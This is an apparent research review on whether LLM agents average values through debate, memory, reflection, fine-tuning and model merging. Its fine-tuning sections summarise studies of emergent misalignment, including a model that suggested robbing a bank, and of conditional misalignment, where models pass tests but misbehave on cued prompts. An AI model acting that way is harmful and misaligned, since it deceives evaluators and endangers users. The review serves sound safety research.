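Firsova, Khammassi and colleagues, in *Non-Bayesian Social Learning for Modeling Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, left the updates to the model, gpt-oss-120b. Groups of 12 and 23 agents tried to identify a film from three candidates. In each of 15 rounds, an agent received a private clue, such as "crime", and updated its probabilities. A second prompt then showed it its neighbours' probabilities and told it to revise its own. The researchers compared the agents with a rule that has a Bayesian step for the clue and a geometric average for the neighbours:

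new probability of a film ∝ (first agent's probability)^(w₁) × (second agent's probability)^(w₂) × …

The weights add to 1, so this is a weighted average of log-odds. With equal weights, agents with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9 for one of two options move to 0.75, not to the ordinary average of 0.70. Two agents at 0.8 stay at 0.8, so the rule can't count the same evidence twice. But it also can't reach the Bayesian result of 0.94 when their evidence is independent, which is why the framework's name includes "non-Bayesian".

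The agents' beliefs stayed close to the predictions, and the gap didn't grow. This is evidence that agents can combine clues in a roughly Bayesian way, but weaker evidence for geometric averaging. Firsova and colleagues didn't compare their rule with ordinary averaging, and both rules would lead agents to the right film after enough good clues. They also split each round into separate steps for evidence and social influence, and agents in a free conversation might not keep the two apart.

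### Does debate leave beliefs unchanged on average?

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, assume a Bayesian rule in their theory and then compare its prediction with real debates. In the theory, each agent has a count for every possible answer and adds one for each neighbour that gives it. Suppose an agent has a total count of n and a probability p for the correct answer. It hears m answers, each of which is correct with probability p on average. Its expected new probability is

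(np + mp)/(n + m) = p

Debate may move an agent toward or away from the truth, but the expected change is zero, which makes the process a martingale. In experiments by Choi and colleagues, the agents' mean accuracy stayed roughly level from round to round, consistent with the theory.

Accuracy that stays level is weak evidence that agents are Bayesian. Agents that copied one another at random or ignored one another would show the same pattern. Level accuracy may even count against Bayesian updating, because someone who knows the answer should expect a Bayesian agent's belief in the truth to rise as it learns. For example, an agent that starts from even odds and receives one signal that is right 80% of the time gives the truth an average probability of 0.68. A second independent signal of the same accuracy raises this to 0.76. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* explains that a Bayesian agent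 can't expect new information to shift its belief in any particular direction, but that is the expectation of an agent that doesn't know the answer.

The agents in these debates could catch one another's mistakes, even if they may have had little else to learn from one another. *PACE* (2026) argues that agents with the same prompt can't gain information by talking, since none of them has evidence the others lack. On arithmetic problems, however, a single Qwen2.5 agent was right 81% of the time, while a majority vote among five agents that hadn't yet talked was right 99% of the time. The agents' mistakes must rarely have coincided, so a Bayesian agent that knew this would have followed the majority. After five rounds of debate in which every agent saw all the others' answers, a majority vote was right only 67% of the time.

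### How language models handle evidence themselves

More direct tests record a model's belief before and after it receives evidence. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured the probabilities that models gave to possible answers, then suggested an answer and measured them again. They describe the change as

log(new odds) = c × log(old odds) + effect of the suggestion

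Under Bayes' rule c is 1, because new evidence is no reason to discount what the agent already knew. On arithmetic problems, c was between 0.20 and 0.65 in all nine models. If a model favours its own answer over another by 9 to 1, and a suggestion multiplies the odds of the other answer by 3, Bayes' rule leaves the model favouring its own answer by 3 to 1. With c = 0.4, the original odds shrink to 9^0.4, or about 2.4 to 1, so the model ends up slightly favouring the other answer.

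Averaging log-odds would produce a value of c below 1, since any weight on the source reduces the weight on the agent's own belief. In this respect the models look more like averagers than Bayesians. They also failed to use knowledge they had. On one set of logic problems, models adopted a suggested answer 93% to 100% of the time when solving the problem, even though the same models correctly rejected that answer when asked to check it.

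Step-by-step reasoning can bring a model's updates much closer to Bayes' rule. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, invented families of proteins and told models how likely each test result was for each family. The models then had to update their probabilities for the families as results came in. Without reasoning, even the better models often identified the most likely family but gave it far too much or too little probability. With reasoning, recent open models came close to the exact Bayesian answer, regardless of how many results they had seen. When the calculation had no exact solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly by reasoning alone but well when it could run code.

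Agents discussing values rarely receive likelihoods in their prompts, so these successes are better evidence of what models can do than of what they normally do. Filbry and colleagues also found that most models gave inconsistent probabilities for related events in over half of cases when each question came in a separate chat. Within a single chat, Gemini was inconsistent in only 10% of cases. An agent whose context is cleared between tasks may therefore have no stable prior to update.

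*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) proposes two checks that don't require knowing the right answer. The first moves one piece of evidence to a different position, which should not change a Bayesian agent's final belief. The second presents two pieces of evidence together and tests whether their combined effect on the odds is the product of their separate effects. Models that forecast well overall did not necessarily pass. The same checks would work for opinions about values, where there is no agreed answer.

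### What counts as evidence for a value?

All of these tests concern claims that are true or false. A value is a disposition to choose, and philosophers disagree about whether anything can be evidence for a value.

According to one view, a value can rest on a moral belief that evidence can support. An agent might protect privacy because it believes that privacy matters more than convenience in some cases. A persuasive argument, a case that exposes an inconsistency, or the judgement of someone who has thought carefully about the question could each make that belief more probable. This view explains why people give reasons in moral disagreements and sometimes conclude that they were wrong. It also implies that if two agents are each 0.8 confident in a moral belief for independent reasons, both should become more confident when they learn each other's views.

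Bayesian updating is difficult here because an agent would have to know the likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely another agent is to favour privacy if privacy really does matter more than if it doesn't. Shao and colleagues could state that each report was right 65% of the time because they had generated the answers themselves. Nobody can measure the accuracy of moral judgements that way. Agents built on the same language model also learned their judgements from the same training, so a second agent's agreement adds little unless that agent offers a new argument. If values do respond to evidence, a group of copies that grows more confident just by agreeing is probably counting the same evidence more than once.

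Others hold that basic values aren't beliefs, so no evidence can support them. On this view, if one agent cares more about privacy than another, neither is mistaken about the world. Varshney (2013), in *Bounded Confidence Opinion Dynamics in a Social Network of Bayesian Decision Makers*, makes a similar distinction by applying his model to questions such as whether a bill will pass, but not to whom someone will vote for. The view that values aren't beliefs explains why people can still disagree when they share all the facts, but it explains less well why moral argument seems to be more than pressure.

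Bayesian updating can change what an agent does without changing its values, because it changes the agent's factual beliefs. Suppose an agent considers a data leak as bad as losing 1,000 minutes and puts the chance of a leak at 1%. It discloses data only if doing so saves at least 10 minutes. If it learns that the chance is 3%, its threshold rises to 30 minutes, although it still cares about privacy just as much. An experimenter who wants to detect a change in the value itself has to tell the agent the chance of a leak and keep it fixed.

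If there can be no evidence for basic values, averaging may be a reasonable compromise between agents that want different things, rather than a poor approximation to Bayesian reasoning. Two agents at 0.8 would then have no reason to move to 0.94. Counting a repeated opinion more than once wouldn't be an error of inference, but it may be unfair, because an agent that many others hear gets more say.

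An experiment can show whether agents behave as if moral evidence exists, though it can't settle whether it does. An experimenter could state all the relevant facts, then show an agent two judgements in favour of privacy. In one condition, the experimenter would tell the agent that the judgements' authors worked independently, and in the other that the second author copied the first. An agent that treats the judgements as evidence should shift its disclosure threshold further in the first condition, while one that averages with fixed weights should shift it equally in both.

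## Do shared memory, retrieved notes and reflection average an agent's values?

Without retraining, an agent can carry a change of view from one conversation into the next only through memory. Memory could average an agent's values at some steps but not others, so it helps to follow one note from start to finish.

### What happens to a note

Writing a note can change the meaning of what it records, even before an agent retrieves it. Dabas and colleagues had a simulated user mention personal habits, such as eating fast, in casual conversation, and let three widely used memory programs choose what to keep. The programs often dropped the context and kept a general instruction to be quick. These notes worsened 35% to 41% of the important settings in GPT-5.4's tool calls, compared with 5% to 9% for neutral notes.

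Storage by itself combines nothing. A note that favours privacy and one that favours convenience can sit side by side indefinitely.

When a new task arrives, the software ranks the notes by their similarity to a query and passes only the top few to the agent. This step selects notes, since every note below the cut gets a weight of zero. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the three agents received one, three and four records per task. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) describes a case in which the search missed a user's lasting dietary preferences, although they were in memory, because they didn't resemble the current query. Over that user's 20 tasks, an agent using a summary that a language model kept up to date earned 0.18 more reward than one using the search, mainly because the search had missed relevant notes.

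The agent then reads the retrieved notes along with its instructions. If one note favors privacy and another favors convenience, the agent could average them by choosing something in between. It could also copy one note or ignore both.

Some systems have a model summarise several notes and store the result. A summary such as "usually protects privacy, with exceptions" might average them, but a summary can also omit the minority view or exaggerate the majority's. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* gives a hypothetical example in which repeated rewriting turns a mild preference into a strong one. If experiments showed this effect, averaging couldn't explain it, because the average of notes that all rate a preference at 0.6 is still 0.6, however often a model recalculates it.

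### Which notes reach the agent?

Suppose a shared store holds six notes on how far privacy should outweigh convenience, with scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. An agent that averages the whole store gets 0.5, whatever its own view. If agents instead retrieve only the three notes nearest to their own views, an agent at 0.25 retrieves 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, which average 0.2, while an agent at 0.75 retrieves the other three, which average 0.8. If both adopt the average of what they read, the gap between them grows from 0.5 to 0.6.

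Near the middle, a tiny difference in an agent's starting view determines which way it moves. An agent at 0.49 retrieves 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7 and moves to 0.4, while one at 0.51 retrieves 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8 and moves to 0.6. If each has its own copy of the store and adds its new view as a note, the first agent next retrieves 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and moves to 0.3, while the second moves to 0.7.

Retrieval resembles bounded confidence, but the search returns a fixed number of notes, however far their values are from the agent's. If the store contained only the three highest notes, the agent at 0.25 would retrieve all three and could move to 0.8. With a confidence bound of 0.3, it would ignore them.

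The example assumes that a search finds notes with similar views, but ordinary embeddings can miss stance, so a real search may return a mixture. If the search ignores stance entirely, the three notes are a random draw from the six, and only 2 of the 20 possible draws contain notes from one side alone. For every agent, the expected average of the three notes is then 0.5, with a typical deviation of 0.14. An agent that averages the notes from such a search is in effect averaging the whole store, with some random error.

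The groups that Probine and colleagues studied worked much like this, because the software showed each agent a random selection of its neighbours' earlier posts. Their results may not apply to agents that search for notes themselves. A query like "set up an account" reveals little about an agent's values, but "reasons to put privacy first" is more likely to match notes on one side. No experiment seems to have measured how far retrieval favours an agent's existing view. An experimenter could score every note in a store, let agents with different views search it, and compare the scores of the notes they retrieve with the store's average.

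In a shared memory, influence also depends on how much each agent writes. If one agent writes eight of ten notes, a random draw gives it 80% of the weight on average. Batra and colleagues found that agents favour text labelled as their own, so unsigned notes may add to this influence if a reader mistakes another agent's note for its own.

### Do agents copy the notes they retrieve?

Xiong and colleagues had agents running on GPT-4o-mini query medical records, plan a car's path and identify network attacks. The more a new case resembled a retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembled the output stored with that case. Some of this correlation would appear even if the agents ignored their memory, because similar cases tend to have similar correct answers.

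A second test gives better evidence of influence. When the researchers replaced the outputs in the driving agent's retrieved examples with correct ones, the agent did better immediately. If the agent had been storing all its own results, the gap between runs with and without the corrections then widened as its errors accumulated. The agent's success rate was 41% with a fixed set of examples, 32% when it stored every result, and 51% when it stored only results that passed a strict check.

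These experiments show that agents follow examples, but they don't test copying against averaging. The driving agent retrieved one example at a time, so copying it and averaging with a heavy weight on it would look alike. A better test would show the agent one example that passes an obstacle on the left and another that passes it on the right. (The average of two good paths may be a collision.)

Dabas and colleagues came closer to testing averaging. In 21 scenarios, they kept the number of notes fixed and varied the share that described an impatient user, with neutral notes making up the rest. They measured the degradation rate, which is the share of important settings that got worse. With no notes about impatience, the rate was 0.07 for both models tested. GPT-5.4's rate rose steadily to 0.31 when all the notes described impatience. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate was already 0.88 when a quarter of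 them did, and 0.89 when all did. If Gemini's rate had risen in proportion to the share of these notes, it would have been about 0.28 at a quarter.

Gemini may still have averaged. The neutral notes contained no preference about speed, so an agent that averages only the relevant notes should respond fully to a single note about an impatient user. The scoring also counted small and large steps toward a worse setting equally. Mixing notes about an impatient user with notes about a patient one would be a clearer test.

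The wording of a note also affects its weight. For Llama 3.3, replacing words in the notes that also appeared in the tool's settings reduced the extra degradation from 0.33 to 0.24. All these notes described a user's preferences, so the results show that memory can change an agent's behavior, but not that the agent adopted those preferences as its own.

### When a stored rule returns as evidence

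Suppose an agent stores the rule "always ask for consent twice" and follows it in its next ten tasks. It then reviews the records of those tasks, sees that it asked twice and succeeded, and writes the same rule again. If the rule is faulty, *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) calls this cycle "error reproduction". Deleting the original rule doesn't end the cycle, because the records and any rules drawn from them remain.

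The agent is counting one opinion several times, as in persuasion bias. An experimenter who fitted an averaging model would find a growing weight on the agent's old value and might mistake it for stubbornness.

Wang and colleagues compared four memory designs over ten rounds of updates, using three models and three sets of simulated tasks. Agents that stored raw records did better than agents that stored only rules and summaries in seven of the nine combinations of model and task set. In eight of the nine, the best design kept the raw records, drew fresh guidance from them when needed and discarded that guidance after each task. For Qwen3-Coder-Next on simulated science tasks, this design succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 44% for raw records and 34% for stored rules. However, *From Storage to Experience* warns that raw records can mislead an agent when the context changes slightly.

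Wang and colleagues also found associations between earlier and later rules, which fit the proposed cycle but don't prove it. Their tasks had correct outcomes, so failures could reveal a faulty rule. A value that reproduces itself in this way might cause no failures and so be much harder to notice.

### Does influence outlast the message?

Liu (2026), in *BOUNDARY_SYNC*, concludes that agents influence one another only through the current prompt, and that this influence doesn't accumulate as the DeGroot model predicts. Groups of five GPT-4o agents with different personas assessed gender stereotypes about occupations by dividing probability among several categories. In one version, which Liu ran ten times, the agents saw the others' average answer only every second round.

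Liu blended each agent's previous answer with the others' answers, then measured the distance between that blend and the agent's new answer. A distance of 0 means the new answer matches the blend exactly. The distance averaged 0.046 in rounds where agents saw the others' average and 0.116 in rounds where they didn't, and it showed no lasting decline. When agents saw the others' average in every round, the distance fell from 0.438 to 0.001 over ten rounds.

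The design largely guarantees that influence won't accumulate when the messages stop. Liu describes no memory apart from the message, which contained the others' average and the agent's own earlier answer. Without the message, an agent apparently had no record of that answer. For example, an agent whose persona leads it to answer 0.2 might give a weight of 0.4 to an average of 0.8 and move to 0.44. If the next prompt contains neither number, the agent will probably answer 0.2 again. The DeGroot model predicts that it will stay at 0.44, but only because the model takes the agent's current score as an input, and this experiment removed that score from the prompt.

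The prompts also told agents what weights to use, so the study can't show whether they would average unprompted. In the main experiment, communication reduced the distance between agents' answers and the weighted blend by about 20%, and raising the others' weight from 40% to 50% hardly changed this reduction. That doesn't show that the weights had no effect, because the blend already includes them. An agent that copied the blend exactly would score 0 at any weight. Liu acknowledges that no control group saw only its own earlier answers. Some of the reduction may therefore come from agents repeating themselves.

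In Cisneros-Velarde's free-answer funding discussions, letting agents in evenly split Llama 3 groups reread their two previous opinions lowered the share that ended up favouring partial funding for a neutral item from 82% to 62%. Averaging could explain the drop, because an agent that gives weight to its past opinions changes its opinion more slowly, and each agent had only about ten exchanges. Longer discussions would show whether the groups eventually converge.

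Memory also seems to have reduced the influence of the model default. When the item was "destructive bombs", the share of Llama 3 agents that ended up favouring no funding fell from 62% without memory to 37% with it. A weighted average predicts this drop if an agent's earlier statements take some of the weight that would otherwise go to the default.

### Assigned values in lasting memory

*The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (Atif, Saha and Choudhury, 2026) is the closest experiment to a test of values in memory. It used 1,200 personas based on respondents to the World Values Survey. Each persona had a low, medium or high position on each of two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression. The personas, running on three models, held about 4,000 conversations on topics such as retirement age and water limits for farmers. After each conversation,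 the software stored a summary of the discussion, any change in the agent's stance and the estimated effect on its values. Later prompts included these summaries.

Only 2% to 7% of personas drifted substantially, but more than half failed to express their assigned values from the start. By the end, many moderate profiles had become more traditional and survival-oriented, and some rare combinations of values had become more common. Plain averaging should make rare extremes less common, but the failures at the start could have produced much of the final pattern before the agents influenced one another.

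The low rate of drift doesn't refute averaging either. With only three levels per scale, an agent that moved a fifth of the way toward another would usually stay at the same level. Each persona also took part in fewer than seven conversations on average. Atif and colleagues set out to measure how faithfully agents keep assigned values. A test of averaging would need finer scores, taken before and after each summary.

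### What does reflection do to a value?

When an agent reflects on its earlier statements, it might average them, remove a contradiction between them or move toward its model default. An experimenter can separate these possibilities by choosing what the agent reads. Suppose the default is 0.9:

| Earlier statements | Averaging | Removing a contradiction | Pull toward the default |
|---|---|---|---|
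| 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Above 0.2 |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 or 0.8, or a rule for when each applies | Above 0.5 |

None of the studies here ran this test on a value, but experiments on other judgements favour the default. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) had five models predict the 1-to-10 ratings that accompanied 908 film reviews. When the models then saw their predictions and could revise them, all five got worse. Their mean squared error rose by between 5% (Mistral Large) and 29% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet). People who did the same task improved by 18%.

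Averaging over past statements can't explain this. Each model had made only one earlier prediction per review, so averaging would have returned that same prediction. If rereading the review produced a second, equally accurate prediction, averaging the two couldn't increase the expected squared error.

A pull toward a default can explain this. If a model usually predicts 7 but first gives a harsh review a correct 2, putting 20% of the weight on the default moves the prediction to 3. The models also mostly improved predictions that people had made. Those predictions were less accurate to begin with, so a pull toward the models' usual predictions would have helped. Tao and colleagues found that the revised responses moved toward each model's usual ones, but they don't rule out other causes, such as anchoring on the earlier text.

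Reflection can also leave an answer mostly unchanged. In *Illusions of reflection* (2025), models that reflected on failed attempts at an open-ended task did better on the next attempt, but when they failed again, they made the same type of mistake 85% of the time. The models may have been sticking to their earlier answers, or the same default may have produced the mistake both times.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports results closer to values. The researchers fine-tuned models on data with different shares of harmful examples, then tested them for self-interest with and without reasoning before answering. The table shows the share of aligned answers (those without the harmful tendency) and the fraction of the gap to 100% that brief reasoning closed.

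| Harmful share of training data | No reasoning | 256 tokens of reasoning | Part of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84% | 94% | 61% |
| 75% | 64% | 89% | 70% |
| 100% | 45% | 74% | 52% |

The last column is roughly constant, as it would be if reasoning moved every model the same fraction of the way toward a fully aligned default. This fits a weighted average of the model's immediate answer and that default. But the figures are shares of many answers, so individual answers may have switched completely.

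There is less evidence that reflection removes contradictions, which a model would first have to notice. Tao and colleagues found that models could detect their own errors on multiple-choice mathematics questions, but only weakly on film ratings. Questions about values are probably more like the ratings, since there is usually no calculation to check. Reflection could work differently for contested values, where the default may be weak.

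A change that reflection produces may also disappear when the agent stops reflecting. The models trained only on harmful examples gave aligned answers 74% of the time after brief reasoning, but only 45% of the time without it. An agent that reasons before answering a questionnaire but not before making tool calls could therefore state one value and act on another.

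## Does fine-tuning average the values in its training data?

Unlike reflection, which changes what an agent reads, fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, so its effect on a value remains when someone clears the agent's context. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on short texts about whether privacy should come before convenience, and 70% of the texts argue for this and 30% against. "The model averages its training data" could mean that the model takes a middle position, such as mild support for privacy. It could also mean that the model learns a mixture, arguing firmly for privacy in some answers and firmly against it in others. Alternatively, the developer could train one model on each side and average their parameters. These three cases produce different agents, and only the first resembles what the DeGroot model describes.

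### Why the usual training loss favours a mixture

Standard fine-tuning minimises the cross-entropy loss, which Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, define as the average of −log(probability) that the model gives to the answers in its training data. If the model answers "for" with probability p and "against" otherwise, its loss on the privacy texts is

L(p) = −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

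The slope of L is −0.7/p + 0.3/(1 − p), which is zero at p = 0.7. The loss there is 0.61, compared with 0.69 at p = 0.5 and 0.76 at p = 0.9. It is infinite at p = 1, because the model would then assign zero probability to 30% of the texts.

The model could also answer "it depends", which none of the texts say. If it gives that answer with probability q and splits the remaining probability 70 to 30, the loss rises by −ln(1 − q), so the loss is lowest when q is zero. A moderate view lowers the loss only if the texts are moderate.

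As with copying, we can't tell this mixture from a fixed score of 70 out of 100 by looking at the mean. A model trained to output a number under a squared-error loss would learn to output 70, but language models learn to predict text.

Training with rewards doesn't aim for a 70% mixture either. In the standard method, a penalty keeps the model near its starting point, and Dierking and colleagues give the best possible result as

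new probability of an answer ∝ (old probability) × e^(βr)

where r is the answer's reward and a larger β means a weaker penalty. Suppose the reward is the share of raters who prefer an answer, 0.7 for one and 0.3 for the other, and the model starts at even odds. It then gives the majority's answer 60% of the time when β is 1, 88% when β is 5 and 98% when β is 10. A modest majority among the raters can become near-certainty in the model.

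### How context can select one side

The 70% figure is an overall rate. If all the texts favoring privacy are formal letters and all the texts opposing it are chat messages, the model can reduce its loss from 0.61 to almost zero by always answering "for" in letters and "against" in chats. It then has two firm positions, and a questionnaire written in one format would reveal only one of them.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that a model trained on a mix of harmful and harmless data can pass ordinary tests and still misbehave when a prompt contains cues from the harmful examples. A low average rate of bad answers would then hide a high rate on prompts with those cues.

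One-sided training can also weaken a model's ability to take the opposite view when instructed. Dierking and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 on everyday decisions, always toward one end of a cultural dimension such as collectivism versus individualism. At first, the models could choose answers from either end when prompted. Early in training, they began choosing the trained end on nearly all new questions, and with more training they became worse at following instructions to choose the opposite end. In most of these failures, the model could no longer identify which answer expressed the opposite view. Further training on recognising the views, without instructions to adopt them, restored much of the lost ability and mostly preserved the new default.

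A model's default after training doesn't determine how far a prompt can move it. In an averaging account, fine-tuning would have to change both the default and the weights.

### Five versions of one model

The best evidence that models respond to training by degrees comes from Brockers and colleagues, who fine-tuned Mixtral on Telegram messages about climate change. Another model rated about 30,000 messages from −2 to +2 for agreement that climate change is an important issue. The researchers took the 725 messages nearest to each whole number and trained a separate version of Mixtral on each set. They then had the agents debate, and estimated the point toward which each version's own default pulled it.

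They also prompted each version with the opinion it had been trained on, so each should be compared with the original Mixtral given the same prompts. The last column shows the weight the training opinion would need in an average to produce the change.

| Training opinion | Settling point, prompt only | Settling point, prompt and fine-tuning | Weight required |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1.29 | −0.28 | 0.48 |
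| −1 | 1.47 | 1.10 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 1.72 | 1.24 | 0.28 |
| +1 | 1.95 | 1.44 | 0.53 |
| +2 | 1.98 | 1.81 | None: it moved away |

The settling points follow the order of the training opinions and span 2.1 points after fine-tuning, compared with 0.7 from prompts alone. But they are unevenly spaced. Two-thirds of the range lies between the versions trained on −2 and −1, possibly because messages that reject the issue outright are a different kind of text from mildly sceptical ones. The required weights also follow no pattern, although all five versions had the same number of messages.

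The version trained on strong agreement is the hardest to explain by averaging, because it ended slightly further from +2 than the original. Some of its messages may have expressed only partial agreement, or training on Telegram posts may have weakened Mixtral's usual answer regardless of their content. The second explanation would fit the whole table, because all five settling points fell.

Each version learned from one opinion, so this experiment shows that a model's default can shift gradually as the training opinion shifts, but not what a model learns from several opinions at once.

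### Changing the share of each opinion

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, directly tested training on mixtures of two groups' answers. They chose survey questions that the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, answered differently. From reworded versions of these questions they built 11 training sets, in which the first group's share of the answers ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. They trained three models with seven or eight billion parameters on these sets and measured how often each gave the first group's answer, leaving out responses that matched neither group's.

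On questions that the training covered, the models sided with the majority group at a rate higher than that group's share of the training answers. This held for all three models and all three pairs of groups. If the models had reproduced the mixture, training on data with 70% of its answers from the first group would have produced a model that sided with that group 70% of the time.

Counting only each model's most likely answer could exaggerate a slight lean, but Liu and colleagues found the same pattern when they used the full probabilities. The models may have learned which group to sound like before they learned the exceptions.

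On questions that the training didn't cover, the models' preferences shifted less overall, and the curve had a different shape. Preferences shifted as the first group's share rose from 30% to 70%, but changed little outside that range. A straight line would therefore describe the middle of this curve fairly well but fail for lopsided data.

When the models reasoned before answering, the curve was close to a straight line and the overshoot mostly disappeared. This is the closest match to proportional change in any of these experiments, but it shows only that the mix of answers changed roughly in proportion. Liu and colleagues counted how many answers agreed with each group, and a model can side with one group on 70% of questions without holding a moderate view on any of them.

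The training method affected overshooting more than the model or the pair of groups did. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers, produced some of the strongest overshooting. So did training sequences ending with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer over another. Sequences ending with GRPO, which rewards the model's own sampled answers, produced the weakest.

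### How much of the old preference survives?

If fine-tuning averaged the old preference and the new data, the result would be (1 − w) × old + w × new, where w is the weight given to the new data. Liu and colleagues took 11 versions of Llama 3.1, whose rates of siding with Democrats ranged from 0% to 99%, and trained each version further on each mixture of training data.

After a second round of supervised fine-tuning, every version became balanced at some training mixture between 40% and 60%, whatever its earlier preference. In the averaging formula, this means w is close to 1, so the new data replaces the old preference. DPO looks like averaging with a smaller w, because a balanced training set left the models near their earlier preferences, and the most one-sided models needed a clear majority of opposing answers to become balanced.

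For some starting preferences, no mixture restored balance when the sequence included GRPO. Averaging can produce the same result, because a model that starts at 99% can't reach 50% in one round if w is below about 0.49, even if all the new data opposes its preference. The formula therefore fits the broad pattern, but an experimenter has to measure w separately for each method and sequence.

A preference can also pass to another model through data that states no opinion. Liu and colleagues had the trained models answer ordinary questions, including school mathematics problems, and fine-tuned smaller models on the answers. In every combination they tested, the smaller models shifted toward their teacher's side on the survey questions. The answers contained no explicit opinions, so averaging the opinions in the training data can't predict this shift.

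### Averaging the parameters

Developers can also combine two models by averaging their corresponding parameters, a technique called merging. The parameters of the merged model are exact averages, but its behaviour may not be an average of the two models' behaviour.

A very small network shows how badly this can go. Let R(x) be x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, and suppose a network has two internal units:

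output = b₁R(a₁x) + b₂R(a₂x)

With a₁ = b₁ = 1 and a₂ = b₂ = −1, the output is always x. If the two units swap places, so that a₁ = b₁ = −1 and a₂ = b₂ = 1, the output is still x. But averaging the two sets of parameters gives all zeros, so the merged network outputs 0 for every input, even though the two original networks always agree.

Models fine-tuned from the same starting point are less likely to have this problem, because their units have usually kept the same roles. If θ₀ is the starting parameters and Δ is the change that fine-tuning made, a developer can apply any fraction s of that change by using θ₀ + sΔ. Averaging the fine-tuned model with the original is the case s = 1/2. If Δ is small, the log-odds of an answer change roughly in proportion to s.

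Probabilities then change in proportion only over a narrow range. If fine-tuning raises an answer from 50% to 60%, half the change gives about 55%, which is halfway. If it raises the answer from 50% to 98%, the odds go from 1 to 49, and half the change gives odds of 7, or 87.5%, whereas halfway would be 74%. When Δ is large, even the log-odds may not change in proportion.

Ilharco and colleagues introduced this kind of arithmetic with fine-tuning updates in 2023. Liu and colleagues used it to scale down the last stage of training in their Llama models. Between 21% and 59% of answers on the model's preferred side switched to the opposing group's side when that stage had reversed an earlier preference, compared with at most 6% when it had left an earlier preference in place. Weakening an update can therefore bring back an older value, as averaging the parameters would suggest, but these percentages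 count whole answers, so they don't show whether the model's preference changed in proportion.

### When narrow training changes broad behaviour

Fine-tuning a model on one question often changes its answers to others, which averaging values on that question would not do. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4o, after training on insecure code, gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect after training on wrong advice about health, law and other subjects. When a user needed money quickly, one model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank.

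In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained on medical, financial or sports data gave misaligned answers to between 27% and 35% of prompts outside those subjects.

Wang and colleagues explain this with personas, the many kinds of character that a model learns to imitate from its original training text. Bad advice is more likely to come from a reckless or malicious character, so strengthening that character lowers the training loss. The character then also appears in answers on other topics. They found a pattern of internal activity linked to toxic characters. Strengthening it could produce the misaligned answers, and weakening it could suppress them. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results in four open models and traces the patterns to web texts about villains and domination.

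The effects of narrow training don't always carry over to other topics, and when they do, they don't always push the model in a meaningful direction. In *VISTA* (2026), researchers trained models that read images and text to speak negatively about one target, such as a company. In one model, the share of negative responses about the targets rose from 7% to 85%, while responses about other entities stayed the same. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes two models trained on different team preferences. Their political answers became more spread out than the original model's, but the two models remained similar to each other. The training seems to have made their answers more variable more than it moved them toward either political side.

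Where a trait does spread, the amount can be predictable. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe or flattering answers in one subject and measured how often they did so in others. They varied settings such as the learning rate and the length of training, but not the mixture of good and bad answers. The two rates followed a line after a probit transform, which converts each rate into a position on a bell curve:

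Φ⁻¹(rate in the new subject) ≈ α + βΦ⁻¹(rate in the trained subject)

Here Φ⁻¹ turns 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 98% into about 2. For illustration, take α = −0.5 and β = 0.6:

| Rate in the trained subject | Rate in the new subject |
|---|---|
| 16% | 14% |
| 50% | 31% |
| 84% | 54% |
| 98% | 76% |

The response in the new subject is smooth but not proportional. Going from 16% to 50% in the trained subject adds 17 points in the new one, while the smaller increase from 84% to 98% adds 22. For unsafe answers, training only the last few layers of the network made the line relating the two subjects less steep. For flattery, the rates were about equal in both subjects whichever layers the researchers trained.

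### Are there thresholds in the share of bad data?

Wang and colleagues kept the training set at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. Misalignment appeared at 25% for subtly wrong health advice but not until 75% for insecure code. The internal pattern linked to toxic characters had already become more active at 5%, when the models' misalignment score was still zero. Part of the threshold may therefore come from the test, which counted only clearly malicious or unethical answers.

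A competition between characters could also produce a real threshold. Suppose a reckless character starts with odds of 1 to 99, each bad example triples those odds, and each good one divides them by 1.5. After 200 examples, the character's probability is close to zero if 25% of them were bad, but about 99% if 30% were. Fine-tuning isn't exact Bayesian updating, but this shows how examples with fixed effects can add up to a sudden change. The threshold depends on how strongly each kind of example favors a character, which could be why it differed between code and health advice.

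*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (Ouyang, T and Jin, 2025) also found a curved response in GPT-4o. In finance, health and law, answer quality improved sharply as the share of correct data rose from 10% to 25%, then levelled off. Moral alignment results were noticeably worse only when more than 75% of the data was wrong. The paper contradicts itself about whether small amounts of wrong data do harm, so its results are better evidence for a curve than for any particular safe limit.

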